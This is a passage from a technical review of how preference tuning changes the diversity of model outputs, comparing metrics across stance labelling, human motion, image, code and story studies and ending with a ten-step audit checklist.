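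Directly labeling the side each answer takes, like the ratings Dierking and colleagues collected, avoids these problems if the judge is reliable. Scores based on contradiction seem to reflect stance more closely than embeddings do, but incoherent answers can also contradict each other, as the Olmo 3 results illustrated.

### Disagreement between people or noise within them

Even when the labels are correct, pooling the answers of many simulated people can mislead an auditor. Suppose two groups of 20 simulated people answer a yes-or-no question several times. In the first group, ten people always say yes and ten always say no. In the second, everyone tosses a coin each time. Both groups split their answers about evenly and have an entropy of about 0.69 nats, but only the first contains people with different views.

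Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, designed their tests around this distinction. In one task, people chose which of 88 colour chips they most associated with a word such as "chalk". Each person did this twice per word, so the researchers could compare variation between people with variation within each person. In the other task, people judged, for example, whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A clustering model then estimated how many different concepts of an animal or a politician the group held.

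Murthy, Ullman and Hu gave the same tasks to ten open models and created simulated people by varying the temperature or the prompt. No model matched the human group's variety on the colour task. A few did on the similarity task, none of them trained with RLHF or the AI-feedback equivalent. Compared with their counterparts without such training, the models with it had similar or less variety between simulated people on the colour task, except for the Gemma models when the researchers varied the temperature.

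Prompts made of unrelated, shuffled text increased variety more than descriptions of people did. This suggests poor steerable range, because describing a particular person should shift the answers in a particular direction, whereas random text should not. The tasks concern colours and concepts rather than values, so the evidence about viewpoints is indirect.

### Choosing a default openly

A narrow default can be a reasonable choice. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that may suggest recipes with meat or dairy until it learns that the user is vegan. A developer may also prefer one considered position to a random mixture that gives two users different advice on the same question by chance. A mixture matters less if each answer sets out several views. A developer who chooses a narrow default shouldn't claim that tuning kept the model's default range, but can state the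 intended default and show that users can override it.

Stance-distribution matching, a training method that Dierking and colleagues propose, requires the developer to state the intended default as numbers. The developer specifies a target q, the share of answers that each viewpoint should have. Training then maximises, on average over prompts,

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) − λ · KL(p ‖ q)

where E[r] is the expected reward, p is the distribution of viewpoints in the model's answers, and λ is the weight of the added penalty. For each prompt, the exact solution gives viewpoint s a share proportional to

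p_RLHF(s)^(1 − a) · q(s)^a, with a = λ/(λ + β)

where p_RLHF is the distribution that ordinary RLHF would produce. The new penalty changes how often each viewpoint appears but leaves the distribution of answers within a viewpoint as it was. Preserving both sides of an argument this way would therefore not preserve the variety of reasons given for either side.

Suppose the reference model gives two viewpoints equally often, and every answer for the first gets 0.3 more reward than every answer for the second. With β = 0.01 and no added penalty, the odds for the first viewpoint become e³⁰ to one. With the penalty at λ = 1 and a 50/50 target, the odds are about 1.35 to one, a 57/43 split.

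The method uses an LLM judge to rate the stance of sampled answers. Dierking and colleagues tried it in two runs with the same values of β and λ, each rewarding one side of one dimension and setting a target for another. One run rewarded achievement over care and set a target for hierarchy. The probability of an answer favouring achievement rose from 43% to 97%, and the KL divergence from the hierarchy target, which is 0 for a perfect match, fell from 0.58 to 0.24. The other run rewarded indulgence and set a target for individualism, and the divergence from that target fell from 1.12 to 0.67. This improvement was proportionally smaller, partly because many questions about individualism also involve indulgence, so the two aims conflicted.

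The match is also weaker than the formula implies, because the method pools stance ratings across all relevant prompts. Estimating p for each prompt would take many samples. With pooling, a model could take one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest, and meet a balanced target without offering both views on any single question. Dierking and colleagues argue that the pooled target suits deployment better, because the mix of views across requests matters most there. But an auditor who wants to know the range of views on each question would have to sample each one repeatedly.

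The same judge rated the answers during training and measured the result, so a second judge would strengthen the evidence. Dierking and colleagues leave open whether models trained this way can still take either side on request.

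## Images and human motion: spread scores and multimodality scores

Researchers who study generated human motion use one score for variation across all prompts and another for variation within a single prompt. In one study of preference tuning, the score across prompts barely changed, while the within-prompt score fell by more than a quarter. Image researchers mostly use general distances between pictures, though some now measure particular attributes such as faces and artistic style.

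### Two scores for motion

A text-to-motion model turns a description such as "a person walks in a circle" into the movements of a skeleton. The score called Diversity takes P random pairs of motions, usually for different descriptions, and averages the distance between their feature vectors v and v′:

Diversity = (1/P) · Σ ‖v − v′‖

MultiModality compares motions for the same description and averages the results over descriptions. It is the multimodality score from *Action2Motion*, with text descriptions in place of named actions.

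Evaluations commonly use 300 pairs for Diversity and ten pairs per description for MultiModality.

The features usually come from a text encoder and a motion encoder that researchers train together. *MotionRL* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2024) gives the training objective, which moves a motion's vector toward the vector of its own description and pushes it away from the vectors of other descriptions until they are a set distance apart. This makes the features suitable for checking whether a motion fits its description, but not for counting the different motions that fit the same description. If left-handed and right-handed waves both have the caption "a person waves", training moves their vectors toward the same point.

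### Before and after preference tuning

In *Exploring Text-to-Motion Generation with Human Preference*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2024) tuned MotionGPT, a language model adapted to produce motion. Six graduate students chose the motion in each pair that better matched the description. The researchers then trained one model with RLHF and another with a variant of DPO. In the table, text match is the share of motions for which a retrieval test ranked the correct description first.

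| Model | Text match | MultiModality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real motion | 0.494 | – | 9.463 |
| MotionGPT | 0.405 | 3.495 | 9.393 |
| After RLHF | 0.415 | 3.196 | 9.303 |
| After DPO | 0.426 | 2.523 | 9.356 |

MultiModality fell by 9% with RLHF and by 28% with DPO, while Diversity changed by 1% or less. Sheng and colleagues list both among their quality scores and conclude that the tuned models match the text better at comparable quality, but of these two scores only Diversity stayed comparable.

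A rough calculation shows why Diversity hardly changes when motions for the same description become less varied. If we treat the reported averages as root-mean-square distances, variation within descriptions contributes 3.495² = 12.2 to MotionGPT's total of 9.393² = 88.2. The rest comes from differences between descriptions. A model that always gave the average motion for each description would therefore still score √(88.2 − 12.2) = 8.7, only 7% less. Diversity mainly measures differences between motions such as walking and jumping, so it can't establish that a model still has several ways of doing either.

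The fall in MultiModality doesn't prove that the model lost good alternatives. The students skipped 1,312 of the 3,528 pairs, mostly because neither motion looked realistic, so some of MotionGPT's variation came from unrealistic motions. Sheng and colleagues also ran DPO on all the model's weights instead of a small set of added ones. MultiModality was then 3.285, much closer to MotionGPT's score, but text match dropped to 0.394, below MotionGPT's. Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the distributions of features in generated and real examples, also got worse. A developer who chose between the two DPO models by MultiModality would have picked the one that followed descriptions less well.

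*MotionRL* reports Diversity but no multimodality score. Its starting model, InstructMotion, had already been through reinforcement learning to improve text match. Liu and colleagues trained it further with rewards for text match, closeness to recorded motion, and the score of a network that predicts human preferences. Diversity fell from 9.741 to 9.653. They treat higher Diversity as better, so by their standard this is a slight decline. Sheng and colleagues treat Diversity closer to that of real motion as better, and they put real motion at 9.463, so by their standard the same change is an improvement. Liu and colleagues base their conclusions on text match, FID and human preference rather than Diversity.

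The reward for closeness to recorded motion is highest when a generated motion has the same features as the recording for that description. A model that maximized this reward would have the same Diversity as the recordings but zero MultiModality. The other rewards and the KL penalty can keep a real model from going that far, but if they failed, Diversity wouldn't show the lost variation within each description.

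### Jitter can replace a missing movement

MultiModality is the better of the two scores for detecting narrowing, but it can rise for bad reasons. Suppose a model generates a left-handed wave half the time and a right-handed wave otherwise. In feature space, waves with the same hand are identical and waves with different hands are 1 apart. Two independently generated motions use different hands half the time, so the expected score is 0.50.

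Suppose we add jitter that shifts each motion's features by 0.4, at right angles to every other motion's shift and to the difference between the hands. Two waves with the same hand are then √(0.4² + 0.4²) = 0.57 apart, and two waves with different hands are √(1² + 0.4² + 0.4²) = 1.15 apart.

| Model | Expected MultiModality |
|---|---|
| Both hands, smooth | 0.50 |
| Both hands, with jitter | 0.86 |
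| Right hand only, with jitter | 0.57 |

Jitter alone raises the score by 72%. A tuned model that has lost the left-handed wave and gained jitter still scores higher than the smooth model that had both left-handed and right-handed waves.

Jitter may affect real features less. Liu and colleagues note that standard scores such as FID don't capture foot sliding and similar artefacts well. But a motion that shows the wrong action would still raise MultiModality, because the encoder learns to separate actions with different descriptions.

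### Perceptual distance as evidence for images

Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. In *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary DPO pushes these models away from realistic images. Their method, APO, penalises errors more heavily in directions where the reference model's predictions change sharply.

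The evidence offered that APO preserves diversity includes two scores tracked during training, the average LPIPS distance between images for the same prompt and the variance of the images' DINO features. APO stayed above DPO on both, and the gap grew as training went on. This supports the claim that APO narrows the model less than DPO does, at least in what these features measure. Showing that APO kept the reference model's range would require a comparison with that model.

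LPIPS compares two images by the internal responses of an image-recognition network at each position, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. It is sensitive to texture, colour and position, so moving the same object to the other side of the picture can count as a large difference. DINO is a network trained without labels to give similar features to differently cropped and recoloured versions of one picture, so its features tend to reflect objects and shapes more than lighting or colour. A tuned model could give every portrait the same face and still keep both scores high by varying the background and clothing. A model that gave every picture the same lighting might lose little DINO variance.

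A toy example from Wang and colleagues shows that a model can keep its outputs realistic while losing range. They trained a small diffusion model to produce points on a circle, then tuned it to favor the right half. DPO produced many points off the circle. APO kept its points close to the circle but, as intended, moved them toward the right half, giving up much of the left. In this example, APO protects against unrealistic outputs but not against the loss of realistic ones that raters like less.

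In *DiverseGRPO*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) also rely on general scores and build one of them into training. They group images for the same prompt by DreamSim, a distance designed to match human judgements of visual similarity. An image in a group containing n of the N images receives a bonus proportional to √(N/n). On one open model, their method's average DreamSim distance was 0.152, compared with 0.128 for Flow-GRPO, an existing reinforcement-learning method that they ran without its KL penalty.

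Because the training rewards images that DreamSim places in small groups, a higher DreamSim distance is weak evidence of a wider range. Three other scores also improved, but Liu and colleagues use them to measure how far the tuned model's images moved from the base model's. These scores can change when the model adopts a new style, even if its images are as varied as before.

### Measuring faces, style, layout and tone separately

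Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the general score with four specific ones. Their benchmark has 800 prompts for each attribute:

- **Identity.** A face-recognition network turns each portrait into a vector, and the score is the average cosine similarity between faces. Lower means more varied.
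- **Artistic style.** For each generated picture, a program finds the real painting with the most similar style features. The number of different paintings found gives an estimate of how much of the collection the model would reach with unlimited samples. Chen and colleagues divide this by the same estimate for a separate set of real paintings.
- **Layout.** A detector draws a box around each object. The program matches the boxes in two images for the same prompt, adds up their overlaps and divides by the larger number of boxes. The score is 1 minus the average result.
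- **Tone.** The score adds the standard deviations, across images, of average saturation, average brightness and contrast.

They tuned FLUX.1 Dev, an open image model, with four methods, using a reward model trained on human preferences:

| Model | Tone | Layout | Style | Identity (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX before tuning | 0.408 | 0.563 | 0.179 | 0.280 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.259 | 0.488 | 0.130 | 0.348 |
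| Flow-GRPO | 0.168 | 0.389 | 0.044 | 0.391 |
| SRPO | 0.352 | 0.580 | 0.234 | 0.259 |
| D²-Align (Chen and colleagues' method) | 0.412 | 0.636 | 0.253 | 0.251 |

Flow-GRPO got the highest reward and lost the most range, with style coverage down by 75% and tonal spread by 59%. When 20 evaluators chose which of the five models had the best range of tones, they picked Flow-GRPO 7.7% of the time and the original FLUX 26.7%.

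A model can gain variety in one attribute and lose it in another. SRPO improved on FLUX in identity, style and layout, but its tonal spread fell by 14%. When Chen and colleagues added a second reward for matching the prompt, DanceGRPO's faces became more varied than FLUX's, at 0.252, while its style coverage was 40% below FLUX's. An auditor who checked only faces would have passed that model. Chen and colleagues didn't compute LPIPS or DINO spread for these models, so we can't tell whether either score would have shown the losses.

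Most prompts specify the variation being tested, such as "an elderly South Asian woman" or a painting "in the style of Rococo". The results for identity, style and tone therefore mainly concern the steerable range. D²-Align's high scores show that its outputs vary when the requests vary, but not that it would produce many styles for a user who didn't name one. Layout is different because its prompts specify the object and how many to show, but usually leave the exact positions to the model.

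Specific scores can also reward mistakes. Suppose two images each show three boats in the same places, as the prompt requested. Their layout similarity is 1, so the score is 0. If one image has two extra boats, the similarity drops to 3/5 and the score rises to 0.4, although the only change is a counting error. The tone score can also miss errors, since a model that made bright pictures for dark prompts and dark ones for bright prompts could keep its full spread. An auditor also needs to check that each image follows its prompt.

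### Asking people about a named attribute

Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, tested whether people can judge the diversity of images. They built image sets with known variation. For example, one set had roses in eight colours, and another had eight kinds of flower that were all red. The test was about colour, so the intended answer was that the roses were more diverse.

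When the question didn't name the attribute, raters gave the intended answer for only 26.7% of comparisons between sets of eight. They could reasonably have judged by another attribute, since eight kinds of flower are also diverse. Naming the attribute raised the figure to 53.3%, and asking raters to count the different colours before answering raised it to 77.9%. With sets of four, naming the attribute was enough to reach 82.5%.

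The researchers then compared five image models on 86 pairs of an object and an attribute, such as the material of a coffee cup. Raters saw two sets of eight images at a time and agreed closely with one another. The Vendi Score, computed with various image features, matched the raters' choice in about 65% of cases, excluding ties, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement rose to about 80% in the roughly one quarter of comparisons where the raters' counts differed by more than four. A general score is therefore more useful for detecting a large loss in the named attribute than a small one.

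The scores were even worse at detecting ties, which are pairs of sets that people call equally diverse and that should therefore have similar values. Albuquerque and colleagues measured how well the gap between two values separated ties from other pairs, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was below 0.6 for every choice of features. In an audit, a developer who claims that tuning preserved range is claiming something close to a tie, so a small change in the Vendi Score is poor evidence for that claim on any one prompt.

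The score did better when results from many prompts were combined. Its overall rankings of the five models never reversed a significant human result. But with two of the three feature sets in the main comparison, it put Imagen 3 significantly ahead of Flux 1.1, where people found no significant difference. The study compared separate finished models rather than one model before and after tuning, so it doesn't show how the score would react to the changes that preference tuning makes.

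The choice of features mattered most when something other than the named attribute varied. Features from Inception, an older image classifier, did well on the models' images, where low diversity usually meant near-identical pictures. But they did poorly on the constructed sets, where, for example, the animal could stay the same while the background changed. Albuquerque and colleagues also tried features from a network that reads a question along with the image. Asking about the relevant attribute gave no consistent advantage over asking where the Eiffel Tower is, so the network evidently made little use of the question.

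A more promising approach was to have a multimodal language model count the values of the attribute in both sets, as the human raters had done. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the intended answers more often than people did. But that test used only the constructed sets, in which an attribute either took eight values or stayed fixed. A tuned model that used six materials for its chairs instead of eight would be a harder case.

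## Programs, questions and stories: narrower form, more usable content

A broken program or a rambling story can raise a diversity score just as a new idea can, so the score may fall after preference tuning because the model makes fewer mistakes. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore measure variety only among outputs of acceptable quality, which they call effective semantic diversity. They report that preference-tuned models score higher on this measure than base models or models given only supervised fine-tuning, even though the preference-tuned models often have lower raw diversity scores.

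### Programs compared by what they do

Programs suit this approach because a computer can check both their quality and their meaning by running them. Shypula and colleagues adapted 108 competition problems into open-ended tasks. Each task describes an input, such as a list of groups of four numbers, and asks for a function that processes it, but leaves open what the function should compute. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program is valid if it runs without errors and returns something on every test input. Two valid programs have the same meaning if they return the same results on all of them. The main score is

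effective semantic diversity = (number of different behaviours among the valid programs) ÷ 32

The table compares models after DPO or reinforcement learning (RL) with the same models after SFT. Each figure is an effect size, the difference between the averages measured in standard deviations. A positive figure means the DPO or RL model scored higher.

| Score | DPO against SFT | RL against SFT |
|---|---|---|
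| Share of valid programs | +0.51 | +3.19 |
| Effective semantic diversity | +0.39 | +2.49 |
| Syntactic diversity | −0.90 | −2.43 |
| EAD (four-word sequences) | −0.63 | −1.20 |
| Embedding distance | −1.52 | −2.29 |

The first two gains for DPO are not statistically significant. The models in the other column all belong to the Tülu 3 family and had already been through DPO, so their large gains don't show that RL works better than DPO. They had no significant advantage in effective semantic diversity over their own DPO versions.

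Shypula and colleagues then discarded the invalid programs and measured the share of the remaining pairs that behaved differently. On this measure the result reversed, and the RL models scored 3.12 standard deviations below the SFT models. Their valid programs repeated the same behaviours more often. The differences in EAD and syntactic diversity became small and non-significant, so EAD barely reflected this loss of variety. Across all programs, EAD had fallen even though usable variety rose.

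### A noisier model with fewer usable programs

A made-up case shows how all these results can be true at once. The reference model writes 8 valid programs out of 32, with six behaviours that occur 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 times. The tuned model writes 28 valid programs, with nine behaviours that occur 12, 4, 3, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 times. The raw score treats every broken program as different from all the others.

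| Score | Reference model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw diversity (share of all pairs that differ) | 0.996 | 0.84 |
| Effective semantic diversity | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Share of valid pairs that differ | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Behaviours expected in eight valid programs | 6 | 4.7 |

Someone who wants working programs gets more variety from the tuned model. But its valid programs cover nine behaviours only because there are more than three times as many of them as before tuning. In a random eight of them, we would expect fewer than five behaviours. The scores also don't show whether the nine behaviours include the original six.

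The general formula for the pairwise score counts a valid program and an invalid one as different, so invalid programs can raise the score. If 16 of 32 programs are invalid and the other 16 all do the same thing, the score is 256/496 = 0.52, the same as when all 32 are valid and split evenly between two behaviours. Shypula and colleagues avoid this problem by removing invalid programs before comparing pairs.

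Their standard of quality is also low. A function that returns the length of its input counts as valid, and a function that adds 1 to a number counts as behaving differently from one that adds 2. The pattern was much the same when they required every program to return a list of integers, but that requirement is still far from checking whether anyone would want the program.

### Better stories that differ less

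For 100 story prompts, Shypula and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini rate the quality of each story and the similarity of pairs, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If two stories have quality V and V′ and similarity s, the pair scores

V · V′ · (1 − s)

They report that preference tuning raised this score above its level after SFT. Their published results for individual models show no clear gain of that kind. The table gives averages over three prompt formats for one line of models, multiplied by 100:

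| Llama 3.1 8B and its Tülu 3 versions | Quality | Raw diversity (judge) | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 33 | 72 | 9.3 |
| After SFT | 57 | 59 | 19.4 |
| After DPO | 88 | 32 | 19.2 |
| After RL | 89 | 28 | 18.8 |

SFT doubled effective diversity. DPO cut raw diversity by nearly half but left effective diversity almost unchanged, because the stories also became much better. If all stories had the same quality, a rise in quality from 0.57 to 0.88 would multiply V · V′ by 2.4, so the average difference between stories could fall by 58% without lowering the score. A steady effective score can therefore support the claim that a model remains useful for producing varied stories, but it doesn't show that the stories differ from one another as much as before.

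Some tuned models did worse than the base model. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta tuned itself, had an effective diversity of only 4.0. EAD stayed between 97.9 and 99.0 at every stage in the table, so it barely reflected the better quality or the greater similarity.

### Several views in one answer

In an earlier paper, *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) gave a similar explanation for the loss of diversity in open-ended question answering. They compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended ones, many of them requests for advice. They sampled five answers per question and measured the similarity of two answers as the number of different words they share, divided by the number of different words across the two.

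Similarity rose from 0.17 to 0.36 on the controversial questions and from 0.11 to 0.34 on the others. The chat model's answers were also about 11 and 4 times as long, and GPT-4 rated them much more helpful. Length alone can raise this kind of similarity. If each word in a topic's vocabulary appears in an answer with probability p, independently of the others, the expected similarity is about

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

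The expected Jaccard similarity between two answers is about 0.05 for short answers that each use a tenth of the vocabulary and 0.25 for longer ones that each use 40% of it, even though the words are chosen at random in both cases.

To find out whether useful content had disappeared, Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 judge how fully an answer from the chat model covered the information in each base model answer. The base model answers with the most information missing from the chat model's answer tended to be unhelpful, and the chat model also gave most of the information in the helpful ones. On controversial questions, the base model usually answered yes or no, while the chat model usually presented both sides.

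Lake and colleagues describe this as a shift from distributional pluralism, where different answers express different views, to Overton pluralism, where a single answer covers the range of reasonable views. Suppose a base model gives one of three arguments at random and a tuned model gives all three every time. Semantic entropy drops from 1.10 to 0, but each user now sees three arguments instead of one. To detect this, an auditor has to count arguments as well as answers. A workshop version of *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* calls for separate measures of semantic and lexical diversity. These would distinguish changes in wording from changes in meaning, but an auditor would still have to decide whether to count answers or arguments.

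Prompting can produce part of the increase in similarity without any tuning. When Lake and colleagues put instructions and a few sample answers in the base model's prompt, similarity on the open-ended questions rose from 0.11 to 0.24, more than half the way to the chat model's 0.34.

The evidence that little of value was lost is weaker. A short answer from the base model can contain an unusual and worthwhile argument and still get a low helpfulness rating because it explains little. An answer can also count as presenting both sides even if it gives one side four paragraphs and the other a single sentence. Lake and colleagues found no sign that the chat model suppressed particular viewpoints, but they warn against assuming that tuned models handle diverse views well in general. They tested models of at most 7 billion parameters.

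Later work supports the explanation only in part. In the study by Shypula and colleagues, invalid outputs accounted for much of the raw diversity of programs, but the valid programs still became more repetitive. Much of Olmo 3's loss of diversity in mathematics also appeared among correct answers. Combining several views in one answer also can't explain a loss of diversity in tasks where each output can express only one option, and a longer story can't easily contain five alternative plots.

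### Models that are more varied than people

A fall in diversity can also bring a model closer to the people it is supposed to imitate. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measure the average similarity of two outputs for the same prompt and divide the model's average by the human average. The result, called the collision ratio, is above 1 if the model is narrower than people and below 1 if it is more varied. For multiple-choice answers, similarity is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so a ratio of 2 means that the model's effective number of choices (of order 2) is half that of people.

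The researchers tested four small instruction-tuned models on 2,647 programming problems. They turned each program into a tree of its grammatical structure, ignoring names and comments, and calculated similarity from the number of edits needed to turn one tree into another. The median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Gemma models were narrower than the human programmers, while both Qwen models were more varied. After SFT on human solutions, all four ratios moved closer to 1, and this held when each model was compared on the same problems before and after training.

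This doesn't establish that the Qwen models could solve the problems in more ways. The human solutions had all passed the original tests, but the models' programs only had to parse as Python, so some of the extra variety may have come from wrong solutions.

In a second experiment, the models answered questions from three opinion surveys on behalf of demographic groups. Three of the four models gave more uniform answers than people did, with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. SFT on more than about 3,000 human answers brought all the median ratios within 10% of 1. Training on fewer answers could make the match worse. On an American survey, one model's ratio rose from 0.99 to 2.22 before returning to about 1 with more data.

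Skobelev and colleagues also prove a bound that explains why enough training of this kind should work. Let p be the distribution of people's answers, q the model's, and C the average similarity of two answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

SFT trains the model to reduce the KL divergence between the human and model distributions, and a model that comes close enough to the human distribution must also have nearly the same diversity. But a model can have the same diversity without matching the human distribution. If people answer yes 70% of the time and a model answers yes 30% of the time, C is 0.58 for both and the ratio is 1, even though the majority answer is different. Skobelev and colleagues therefore also compared the answer shares directly. The median share of probability that would have to move to another answer to match the human shares fell from 0.32–0.76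 before SFT to 0.06–0.11 after it.

They did not test preference tuning, and the bound is less reassuring for it. Preference tuning pushes the model toward a distribution that favours highly rated answers, which may be narrower than the human one however much data the developer collects. An auditor with suitable human answers can still check whether the model moved toward or away from them.

### The same sentence with different words

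Filtering for quality does not help when a model's answers are all good but sound alike. The model might use the same kinds of sentences in every paragraph or end every story with a reconciliation, and an embedding trained on meaning may miss much of this repetition.

In *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024) measure the variety of sentence structures. A parser turns each sentence into a tree of grammatical relations, with each word replaced by its part of speech. A graph-comparison method then assigns smaller distances to sentences with more similar trees, and the score is the average distance between pairs of sentences. "The storm flooded the town" and "The committee rejected the plan" have the same tree, so their distance is 0, though an embedding trained on meaning should put them far apart.

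Guo and colleagues used one output for each of many different prompts. This is a sensible way to measure style, because a habit that a model carries from one subject to the next shows up only across prompts. They compared the scores of six models on five tasks, such as translation and story writing. Syntactic diversity correlated at 0.55 with embedding distance and only 0.13 with the variety of word sequences, so neither score can replace a direct measure of syntax.

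More varied syntax isn't necessarily better, however. Guo and colleagues found that it often went with lower scores on automatic measures of quality. In the programs discussed above, syntactic diversity fell more than any other score between the SFT and RL models, but the difference nearly disappeared when only valid programs were compared. The overall fall is therefore weak evidence that tuning made the structure of working code more uniform.

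### Genre, tone and style in short stories

In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) count story features that a reader would notice. An LLM judge assigns each story one of nine genres, one of three tones (humorous, somber or neutral) and one of three styles (descriptive, action-focused or heavy on dialogue). The judge agreed with human labels in 90% of cases, about as often as people agreed with one another. Across ten stories for the same prompt, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct used an average of only 1.9 genres, 1.8 tones and 1.6 styles.

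One of their experiments suggests that post-training contributes to this narrowness. They trained the base model on fiction, then added between 0% and 100% of the weight difference between Meta's instruction-tuned version and the base model. As this percentage rose, the stories followed the prompt better and were more often complete, but less varied. The fiction training was the same throughout, so it can't explain the trend. However, some of the variety at low percentages may have come from poor or unfinished stories. The weight difference also combines SFT with preference tuning, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

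Solati Dehkordi and Lampos then started from a version with 60% of the changes and trained it with reinforcement learning. One model received a reward for varied genres, tones, styles and character names, and another for the embedding distance between its stories. Both also received a reward for quality. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 0 to 1, where the genre, tone and style scores are higher when the ten stories are spread more evenly over the categories:

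| Model | Embedding distance | Genre | Tone | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.174 | 0.413 | 0.532 | 0.546 |
| Trained for embedding distance | 0.230 | 0.546 | 0.360 | 0.237 |
| Trained for the story features | 0.226 | 0.606 | 0.667 | 0.644 |

Training for embedding distance raised it by 32%, while the style score fell by 57% and the tone score by 32%. The two trained models have almost the same embedding distance, so a developer could not have used that score to tell which one had narrowed in style.

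Human ratings give some independent support for the purpose-built reward. For 30 prompts, three people rated sets of five stories by three models from 1 to 5. DivLM was trained for the story features. DQO rewards embedding spread, as in the mathematics experiments, and DDPO is a variant of DPO meant to increase diversity.

| Model | Embedding distance | Story-feature reward | Human rating of diversity | Human rating of quality |
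|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQO | 0.135 | 0.380 | 2.82 | 4.01 |
| DDPO | 0.236 | 0.638 | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| DivLM | 0.226 | 0.705 | 3.87 | 4.02 |

Embedding distance ranks DDPO first, whereas human ratings and the story-feature reward both rank DivLM first. The comparison covers only three models, and the two rankings differ only in the order of the top two. Fewer than 2% of DDPO's stories were complete in the automatic evaluation, and people tend to give poor texts low diversity ratings, as Solati Dehkordi and Lampos acknowledge. DivLM was also trained on the story-feature reward in the table, so its first place on that measure means little without the human ratings.

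The reward is highest when the stories are spread evenly over the categories, so it builds in one standard of good variety. But a prompt about a haunted house may reasonably produce more horror than romance. Tuning a model toward that balance would lower its genre score, even if readers still had all the kinds of story they wanted.

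## What an audit needs before it can support the claim

Most of the misleading scores in these cases added together changes that a developer needs to keep apart. New wording made up for lost strategies in mathematics, differences between prompts hid a loss within each prompt in human motion, and broken programs counted as variety in code. An auditor can separate such changes by deciding in advance what counts as a different output and then counting. That takes ten steps:

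1. Name the kind of range. Stories trained for embedding distance gained distance but lost variety in tone and style. The auditor should also say whether variety has to appear across answers or within one.
2. Fix the categories before looking at the tuned model's answers. In the metaphor dispute, researchers read two clusters off a plot, and labels later showed that one of them held 3.3% of the answers.
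3. Validate the grouping against people. In mathematics, embedding distances often put two phrasings of one method further apart than two methods.
4. Choose the comparison model. Olmo 3 Think would pass a comparison across DPO alone because SFT had already removed most of its diversity.
5. Set a baseline. A similarity of 0.8 looked like repetition until critics measured how similar answers with different ideas are.
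6. Size the sample for the rarest category that matters. In the traffic example, 16 answers would usually miss a 2% viewpoint.
7. Filter for quality, and report how much the filter removed. In the programming study, usable variety rose while raw diversity fell.
8. Test neutral and steered prompts. Models with almost the same default on cultural questions could take either side on 0.9% or 95% of them.
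9. Report shares and tails as well as an average. Entropy rose in the traffic example while two viewpoints disappeared.
10. Keep one judge out of training. After training on one judge's counts, a mathematics model had lost 18% of its approaches according to that judge and 38% according to another.

An audit can misjudge the effect of tuning if it compares the tuned model with the wrong earlier model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* shows that SFT for Olmo 3 Instruct started from the Think model after its SFT, not from the base model. Instruct's SFT therefore restored a median of 40% of the diversity Think had lost, although comparing Instruct with the base model shows a fall. The same researchers found that 7–30% of the material in six of their 15 test sets overlapped with the tuning data, so an auditor should also check that the prompts are new to the model.

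### Grouping answers by their value to a user

Nobody can list every good story or travel tip in advance, so *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two answers as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names are therefore equivalent.

They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 100. The paper gives the classifier's accuracy as 79% in the main text and 71% in an appendix. To count the different answers to a prompt, a program uses the classifier to compare each new answer with one random member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none match.

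Twenty models released up to early 2025 answered 1,100 prompts ten times each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 different answers per prompt, GPT-4o 2.88 and the small Llama 3.2 1B 6.74. Larger models in a family usually gave fewer. Eight of the researchers also answered 100 of the prompts, and their answers varied more than those of most leading models, although all eight researchers came from one institution. Three leading models roughly matched the researchers when each was given its previous answers and had to produce a new one. Using a system prompt to request unique answers helped only slightly.

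Llama 3.2 1B gave the most distinct answers, but it scored lower than GPT-4o when Zhang and colleagues also measured usefulness. Their measure assumes a user who reads answers one at a time and asks for another with probability 0.8. It counts an answer's quality rating only if the answer belongs to a new group, and it gives later answers less weight because fewer users reach them. On this scale, which goes up to 10, Llama 3.2 1B scored 2.81 and GPT-4o scored 3.27.

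Classifier errors distort the count more than the classifier's accuracy suggests. Suppose the classifier wrongly separates 20% of equivalent pairs and wrongly merges 20% of different ones, and that its errors are independent. Ten equivalent answers would then form 2.0 groups on average, and ten different answers would form 5.5. A complete collapse from ten ideas to one would look like a drop from 5.5 to 2.0, and a model with a count near 2 might be giving the same answer every time. An auditor should run such a classifier on sets with known numbers of ideas to learn what its counts mean.

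### Estimating what the sample missed

The rare categories in a sample give some indication of how many it missed, as *The Statistical Compass* (2026) explains. If f₁ categories appear exactly once in n answers, the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next answer belongs to an unseen category is

unseen share ≈ f₁ / n

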